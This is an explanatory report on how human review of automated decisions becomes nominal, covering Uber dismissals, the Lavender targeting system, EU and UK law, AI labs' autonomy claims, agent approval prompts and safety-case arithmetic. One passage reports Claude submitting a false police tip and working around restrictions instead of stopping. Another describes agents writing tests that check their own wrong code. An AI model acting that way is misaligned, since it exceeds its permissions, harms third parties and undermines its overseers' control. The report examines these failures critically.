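Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers lost their income from the app, and WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, notes that there was no personal contact. The drivers sued under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters.

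Uber answered that people had made the decisions. It said that a specialist team investigated the fraud signals and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the judgment on April 4, 2023. It found on the facts that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". That translation is from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had assisted the drivers' lawyer. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records the same finding. Uber still maintained that its process included meaningful human review.

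The finding covers a small group of drivers, so it does not show how Uber reviews every dismissal. It is still the strongest evidence in any of the four cases, because the judges had heard Uber's account of its reviewers. It also suggests that adding a second reviewer does little if neither examines the case properly.

According to ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, Uber also had to tell the drivers which factors had led to their dismissal and how much weight each carried. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The penalty was for withholding information, though readers of headlines about a fine for "robo-firing" might think it was for the dismissals.

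### The Israeli army's Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer, who described his contribution as a stamp of approval, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

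According to the officers, the main check in those 20 seconds was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If the same rate held for all 37,000, it had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking their sex would remove the women among them, but not a man who shared a name with a militant or had been given a militant's old phone, two of the mistakes the officers described. The sample gave an average error rate but could not identify which of the other people had been wrongly marked.

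The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people the army could attack. The army said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The officers and the army disagree about what Lavender produced, but they could both be right about the review, since a rule can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly agree, but they are anonymous, and no outsider has published records of how long reviews took or how many targets officers rejected. The 20-second figure therefore rests on testimony from people who say they did the work.

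### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly agreed, but it must then provide safeguards. The main ones, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021) in its account of a related case against the taxi company Ola, are the rights to demand human intervention, give one's point of view and challenge the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about how the system reached its result.

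Much therefore depends on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The motor vehicle office clerk from the first section, who has no power to change a refusal, would fail the authority requirement. A doctor who could reverse a denial but spent 1.2 seconds on it would probably fail the requirement to consider all the relevant data.

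The rule also creates an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications and can handle them in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Do applicants have Article 22 rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides, and a person spends ten minutes on each of the 500 cases where an applicant asks for a review | 83 hours | Yes |
| Software decides, and a clerk clicks "approve" on every case after two seconds | 5.6 hours | Yes, but the lender can claim they do not |
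| A person spends ten minutes on every case and can change the result | 1,667 hours | No, because a person decides |

The clerk's review takes less than a day's work and gives the lender an argument that Article 22 does not apply. If nobody challenges that argument, applicants are worse off than if the lender had openly automated the decision, because they lose the right to a proper review on request and get only a two-second one. They also have trouble challenging it because the lender holds the records of what the clerk did. The Uber drivers lost this point in the lower court and won it on appeal.

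### When a score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice rejected one version of this argument in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained its scoring method in general terms but would not say how it weighted the information, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had decided about the loan.

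The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Under the opposite ruling, the lender could have said that one of its employees made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply, and SCHUFA could have said that it had only prepared a number. The applicant would have had no one to ask about the score, because the lender usually doesn't know how it works and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

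Under this ruling, a bank employee's signature does not necessarily protect the company that supplied the score. The same reasoning could apply to other scores, such as a rating of job applicants that recruiters nearly always follow.

However, the judges did not define "draws strongly". A lender that rejects 98% of people with low scores clearly relies on the scores, but this is less clear for one that rejects 70%. The test also differs from the definition of nominal review. A loan officer may study every file and still agree with the score 98% of the time because it is usually right. Her review is real, yet she might be said to draw strongly on the score, so a finding under the SCHUFA test does not prove that a reviewer was careless. The test makes sense for a law meant to let people question a decision, since an applicant may need an explanation even when the score is accurate.

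### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also set by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

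The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This last point is useful because the organization has to produce evidence. A company whose only record is a list of approvals would be in a weak position, even if some of its reviewers were careful.

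The Act also makes it easier to automate decisions. Companies can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A company therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person decided, but it still has some incentive because decisions with meaningful human involvement do not require these safeguards.

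### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty applies whether or not a person makes the final decision, so adding a nominal reviewer does not remove it. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, as SCHUFA does, and deciding whether to end someone's employment.

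The provider must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks guard against anchoring. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

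These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. A July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit, hiring and public benefits, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 mainly concerns what a reviewer is able to do. A provider could build a clear screen with a prominent "reject" button, train the staff and warn them about automation bias, and the staff could still approve every output. Warnings and training did not reliably prevent errors in the experiments in the previous section, which gives some reason to expect this. It is unclear whether an organization in that position would have broken the law. Regulators could say that oversight is not effective if it never catches anything, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

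A promised human role can also affect whether the duty applies. A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment and does not materially influence the decision. If that person in fact approves whatever the system produces, the exemption depends on a review that does not happen. The Act limits this problem by denying the exemption to any system that profiles individuals, which would include most credit scoring.

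The AI Act does not cover military systems, so it would not apply to a system like Lavender even in an EU country's army. The relevant test comes from the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Israel has not ratified the treaty that contains this rule, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it binding on all states. What is feasible depends partly on urgency, and an officer whose unit is under fire may have only 20 seconds to decide. A 20-second check is much harder to defend when the target is a name on a list that the army can check again the next day.

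## What AI laboratories say their agents did alone or under supervision

AI laboratories sometimes say that their models worked alone, for example when a model finds an enzyme or proves a theorem. They also sometimes promise that people will supervise their models, for example when a model can delete files or fill in web forms. Most of these claims concern *agents*, AI models that take many steps toward a goal by themselves, such as searching a database or running code.

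### Five steps in a research result

People and models can divide the work on a problem in many ways. Someone has to choose the problem and give the solver context, such as data, earlier papers and hints about promising methods. During the work, someone may correct mistakes or suggest a new direction. Afterward, someone has to select the best of several attempts and check that it is right.

A laboratory can truthfully announce that a model wrote a proof with "no human input" if nobody steered the model while it ran, even if people did the work before and after. Suppose the laboratory's mathematicians choose 40 open problems that look within the model's reach, attach the relevant papers, and run the model 100 times on each. They then sort through the 4,000 attempts, pick out the promising ones, and check them line by line until they find a correct proof.

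Selecting the correct answer from many attempts can take a lot of skill. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof, but someone still has to recognize it. In mathematics, a computer program can sometimes do this if the proof is written in a formal language. In biology, someone usually has to run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right.

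Some steps also matter more than others. A hint about which method to try could be most of the solution, while choosing a famous problem doesn't help a model solve it. Counting the steps that people did therefore can't measure their contribution as a percentage, though it does show how much of the work a claim covers.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme finding

Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026, that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*). The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody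 yet knows what the new system does.

About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20, which they wrote up as reports. Anthropic said its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work".

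The scientists' own technical report describes a larger role for people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the report's description of two phases. In the first, the search ran "without human intervention" and ended when human reviewers received the agents' reports. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

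| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic's scientists, who set up the search and wrote the prompt |
| Supplying context | Earlier researchers, who had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and the agents, who gathered related enzymes |
| Steering | Nobody during the search, and Anthropic's scientists during the later analysis |
| Selecting | The agents, down to 20 candidates, with human reviewers receiving the reports |
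| Checking | Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work |

Anthropic's statements are consistent if "discovery" refers only to an agent noticing the repeats. If it also includes the later analysis, the sentence about the prompt and the lab work leaves out something people did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for over a year. They had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. Recul reports that he finds it more plausible that the search relied on much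 more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account implies. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Mestre may well have seen the pattern first, but that would not show that anyone guided the agents to it. The initial prompt would be better evidence, because an instruction to look for anything unusual in a DNA database leaves far more to the agents than an instruction to look for repeats beside a reverse transcriptase. The quality of the other 19 reports would also be useful evidence. If most were worthless, picking out the right one took expertise, and the agents' selection was less useful than the drop from 200,000 to 20 suggests.

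Outside scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and he noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed because an agent started from a general instruction and chose on its own which patterns to pursue. Both could be right, since experts can design a search and still leave many decisions to the agents.

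Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. Anthropic's scientists write that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". The agents therefore worked alone on an early part of a result that is still incomplete.

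In its announcement, Anthropic describes its goal as research in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That description fits the enzyme work better than "autonomously" does, but it fits badly with a sales pitch from Zubair Jandali, who heads the company's marketing to healthcare and life sciences customers. R&D World quotes him as saying "Claude can run the work, not help with it".

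In another project, two of Anthropic's models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models began with a long prompt and that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. The outside tests are good evidence that the binders work, but a reader would have to see the prompt to judge how much the models did by themselves.

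### A paper that states who did what

The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees in 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. The paper's algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had been trying to do for decades.

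The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their account of the work in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

This statement is more useful than the word "autonomously" because it attributes the ideas to the model and the checking to people. It is also fairly believable, since researchers usually want credit for their ideas, whereas a company that sells a model gains from crediting the model. The word "minimal" leaves some doubt about how much people steered the model, because an expert might consider a single hint minimal even if the model needed it. Publishing the prompts and the number of failed attempts would remove most of that doubt.

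### Why 26% and 88% cannot be compared

Laboratories also publish figures for how much of their own work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

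It is tempting to subtract 88 from 100 and conclude that AI does 12% of the work at Google DeepMind and 26% at Anthropic. But a single laboratory could report both figures. Suppose its staff and its AI make 100 code changes in a week:

| How the change came about | Changes | Did AI lead? | Did it need a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did everything | 12 | Yes | No |
| AI planned and wrote it, and an engineer corrected one mistake | 14 | Yes | Yes |
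| An engineer planned it, and AI wrote most of the code | 74 | No | Yes |

AI led 26 of these 100 changes, and 88 needed a person. The 14 in the middle row count toward both figures. AI also wrote most of the code in all 100, so the laboratory could advertise a higher number than either.

The real figures also measure different kinds of work. Research and development can include deciding which experiment to run and interpreting the result, while Google DeepMind counted only changes to code. A corrected typo and a month-long rewrite might each count as one change. Anthropic's figure also depends on how its models apply the word "led", and they may overstate Claude's role. The company could test this by having people rate a sample of the same work.

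The rise from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic is more informative than any comparison between the two companies, if the definition and the rating models stayed the same over those six months. Neither company's figure shows whether supervisors caught the AI's mistakes.

### How approval prompts work

Developers of coding agents usually let users supervise the agents through approval prompts. When an agent proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, the software around it checks the action against a set of permissions. The software blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions and normally allows harmless ones, such as reading a project file. For the rest, it pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed action. The user can typically allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse and tell the agent what to do instead.

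Suppose an agent that is fixing a bug asks to delete a folder of temporary files. The developer has to know whether the folder contains anything else to answer properly. If she allows similar commands in future, the agent may delete a different folder without asking. The record will show that she gave permission, though she never saw the second folder's name.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and gave this as a reason to let software screen some actions instead. The figure doesn't show how many of the approved actions users should have refused, and most requests from a good coding agent are probably reasonable. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who keep answering prompts stop paying close attention to them.

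In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be monitoring the whole task instead of approving each action, which could be better supervision if they do monitor it.

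### How developers oversee agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. They spoke to each for about an hour in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week for professional work.

They did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, put actions on deny lists and agreed on a plan with the agent. Many also broke large jobs into small pieces, so that each piece left less room for error and was easier to test.

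Users rarely watched the agent once it was running. Most never sought out its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. One user reported having to stop an agent, rewrite the prompt and start again because redirecting it halfway through did not work.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent had done the work. Some were very thorough, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others let an agent work freely on a prototype. Having the agent fix a mistake could create more work, because it might change other parts of the code too, and the developer then had to review everything again.

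Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in this later review. Developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but also said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A log would record this as a complete review, even though the developer could have missed any mistake specific to Go.

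Testing is the most defensible of these shortcuts, because a test can reveal a fault that a tired reader would miss. It is much weaker when the agent also writes the tests. If the agent has misunderstood what a discount applies to, it can write code that calculates the wrong price and a test that checks for that same price. One developer said that people must therefore take full responsibility for the tests, and that with good enough tests nobody would have to read the code.

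The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to tools that produce more than anyone can read. That is a fair defense of the developers, but it does not justify a company telling its customers that a person has reviewed all its code. The study is also limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and it reports what developers said without measuring how many errors they caught. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip the monitoring. Agents now take on much longer jobs, and it is uncertain whether developers watch those more closely.

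### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

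Claude's false tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

A company can supervise an agent by recording everything it does and still miss a particular action. Submitting a web form looks much like the browsing an agent does thousands of times, and a filter for deleted files or stolen passwords would not flag it. Someone would have to read the text of the form and know that it was false. A person who did so two months later could report the tip but would be too late to prevent it. The agent therefore acted alone by the first section's test, which is whether someone could have changed the outcome before it took effect.

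Reading the records afterward is also expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity at more than $500,000 a day. Promising to log agents' actions is therefore a much weaker commitment than promising to read the logs, and a useful promise would also state how soon the laboratory will read them.

### AI answers in place of human feedback

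People also supervise models during training by judging their answers. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to do this with real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. The ratings help make ChatGPT more useful and less likely to flatter users. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

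Some contractors hired to train AI have used AI to do the work. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

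When a contractor asks a chatbot for a rating, the company receives a machine's judgment after paying for a person's, which is the reverse of hidden human labor. This can harm training. If OpenAI wants people to report when ChatGPT flatters them, and a contractor asks a chatbot that favors flattering answers, the rating may reward the flattery it was meant to correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises a related concern that users' poor oversight of agents could feed back into later training.

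Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, typical punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI or AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published how many the reviewers miss. The signs are also easy to misread, because a skilled person may work quickly and a careful cheat can slow down and edit the text.

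Checking for AI use would not find every bad rating, because people can make bad ratings without AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

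## How the gap makes safety cases wrong

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a vendor sells hospitals software that reads prescriptions and works out doses, and claims that it gets no more than 1% of doses wrong. The evidence is a trial of 10,000 prescriptions in which 74 doses, or 0.74%, were wrong. The vendor argues that a hospital's prescriptions will resemble those in the trial and that the same system will process them, so the error rate should stay below 1%.

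If the vendor's staff were quietly correcting doses during the trial, the evidence covers the software and staff together, so it doesn't support a claim about the software alone. Nominal review undermines the argument rather than the evidence, because the hospital is relying on a check by a pharmacist who only signs.

### What the 0.74% depends on

By itself, the vendor's software gets 2% of doses wrong, or 200 in 10,000. Staff check 70% of the doses, picked at random, so they see 140 of the wrong ones. They catch 90% of those, or 126, and the other 74 reach patients:

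errors that get through = software's error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate) = 2% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.74%

Without the staff, the rate returns to 2%, which is 2.7 times what the trial found.

A provider would more likely send people the doubtful cases, as Expensify does with receipts. Suppose staff check only 30% of the doses, but the software selects doubtful cases well enough that this 30% includes 90% of the errors. Staff then see 180 of the 200 wrong doses and catch 162, so 38 get through. The product's error rate is 0.38%, and removing the staff would multiply it by 5.3. The product's accuracy depends more on people than before, even though the automation rate has risen from 30% to 70%.

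The vendor can't find the software's own error rate from only the doses it handled without staff. Those 7,000 doses contain only 20 errors, or about 0.3%, because staff handled the hard doses. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) found a similar effect when eight setups of the language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. The main setup matched the human coders' labels 69.6% of the time. Counting only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised that rate to 79.0%, though the labels were unchanged.

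The trial result also depends on how many staff were available. The table returns to random checking, under the assumption that the software carries on alone when nobody is free.

| What changes after the trial | Share of doses checked | Wrong doses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 74 |
| Volume doubles and the staff stay the same | 35% | 137 |
| Half the staff leave | 35% | 137 |
| The connection to the staff fails | 0% | 200 |

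In the last three rows the claim of "no more than 1%" is false, although nobody has touched the software.

A designer can avoid these extra errors by making the software wait for a person, but then delays grow whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. Waymo's cars wait for an answer, and in December 2025 the queue grew too long.

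### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to the state commission that regulates robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said that the cars wait until an agent deals with the request, "which usually happens promptly".

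For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer them. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

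Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation checks created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution "during our early deployment", and they had worked in smaller outages. It was now refining them to match its current scale.

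That experience was a poor guide to a larger outage with a larger fleet. On an ordinary day, one car needs help with a double-parked truck and another with a parade, and these requests are spread out enough for a small team to handle. In a blackout, many cars request help with the same problem at once. Prompt responses on ordinary days are therefore weak evidence about how long cars will wait in an emergency.

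*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but the same emergency slowed both the hotline and the remote agents.

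Waymo's representatives said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had delayed both services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although Waymo's letter to Senator Markey included worldwide figures. SFCTA's summary also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

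It is still uncertain how much of the disruption came from cars waiting for agents. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city says its records were not designed to measure the cars' effects and probably leave out many incidents. Waymo could help settle this by publishing how many requests there were and how long each car waited.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and he called the event an "operational management failure". If he is right, the evening could count as a success under a safety case limited to the car, since each car that waited did what its designers intended. The safety case also has to cover the number of agents and show that waiting is safe. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system counts as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal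 risk condition" while it awaits help. He wants SAE's standard to set minimum requirements for that condition, because otherwise a car stopped in an intersection might meet it.

Engineers already plan for a lost connection. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) lists a safe and comfortable stop as a function a vehicle may need if its link to the control center fails. Waymo attributed the problem in San Francisco to its agents having too many requests. A test that cuts the connection to one car would not show how a thousand cars behave when their agents are busy.

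Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This will probably shorten the queue, but it also leaves more decisions to the software. The 7,000 crossings are imperfect evidence for that change because agents had confirmed some of them. The most useful number would be how often an agent told a car not to go when it otherwise would have. If that almost never happened, the confirmations added delay and little safety.

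Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings of George Mason University also saw a need to regulate remote assistance. The city's proposal seems reasonable, since a larger fleet will send more requests for remote assistance in the next blackout.

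### Claiming 0.2% when the rate is 1.9%

Suppose a hospital knows that its software gets 2% of doses wrong and has a pharmacist approve every dose. In its safety case, the hospital assumes that pharmacists catch 90% of the wrong doses, which would leave an error rate of 2% × 10% = 0.2%, or 20 wrong doses in 10,000. In practice, the pharmacists are rushed and nearly every dose they see is correct, so they catch only 5% of the wrong ones. The actual error rate is 2% × 95% = 1.9%, or 190 wrong doses in 10,000.

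The hospital's approval records would look the same in either case, because every dose has a signature. The 10% could be a guess or come from a study in which pharmacists had more time.

An author who has to guess a catch rate can at least show how much the result depends on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in US food benefits. It assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, then repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%. At 60%, reviewing only the cases flagged by AI brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and combining this with ordinary review raised the number to 24. The same exercise would help the hospital only if it covered a wide enough range, because even a 60% catch rate would give an error rate of 0.8%, less than half the real one. Measuring the pharmacists' catch rate would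 be better than guessing it.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI. If the pharmacists wrongly changed 1% of the 9,800 correct doses, they would add 98 errors while removing 10, and the hospital would be better off without their review.

### Why two safeguards may count as one

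Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the software and the pharmacist fail independently, so that she is no more likely to miss an error on a prescription the software finds hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general rule, which drew on earlier work on software reliability, roughly as follows:

chance that both fail = (software's error rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

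The covariance is positive when the software and its reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Say 1,000 of the 10,000 prescriptions have terrible handwriting. The software gets 120 of these wrong, and 80 of the other 9,000. A careful pharmacist misses 55% of the errors on the badly written prescriptions and 5% on the rest, which averages 10% across all prescriptions. She misses 66 of the 120 errors and 4 of the 80, so 70 wrong doses get through. The hospital was right about both averages, but the rate is 0.7% instead of 0.2%, and the covariance is the difference of 0.5 percentage points.

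Ghanem proposes measuring this with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which divides the rate at which a reviewer misses the machine's errors by the rate at which she misses errors from an independent source. The pharmacist misses 35% of the software's errors and would miss 10% of errors planted evenly across the prescriptions, so her ratio is 3.5. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and the ratio can fall below 1 if she is especially good at spotting the kinds of mistake the software makes.

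Shared difficulty is an old problem. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using more AI systems as checkers does not remove the problem either. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures substantially, from about 387 to 131, but the programs still shared many failures.

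In the extreme case, the reviewer defers to the machine. A pharmacist working alone might catch 90% of wrong doses. If she reads the software's answer first and always accepts it, her signature provides no independent check, and all 200 errors get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about two AI models. As their errors become more correlated, their joint miss rate approaches that of one model alone. Ghanem therefore recommends having people form their own judgment before they see the machine's, though this had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

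A pharmacist who approves everything misses every planted error, so her ratio is exactly 1, the value for independence. An assessor also needs her miss rate, because the ratio alone doesn't show that she catches no errors.

Even an attentive reviewer may depend on the machine for her evidence. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that when a driverless car is stationary, its own system, including the sensors, is the primary source of data. If glare hides a cyclist from the cameras, the remote agent cannot see him either. She is partly independent of the software because she may interpret the picture better than it does. But a safety case shouldn't count her as a separate observer of the street.

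### What UL 4600 and recent papers require

Developers of self-driving vehicles can base their safety cases on the UL 4600 standard, now in its third edition as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL defines the system under assessment to include infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect safety, so a company can't leave remote support out of its case just because the staff work off-site. The company also has to identify what people contribute to safety.

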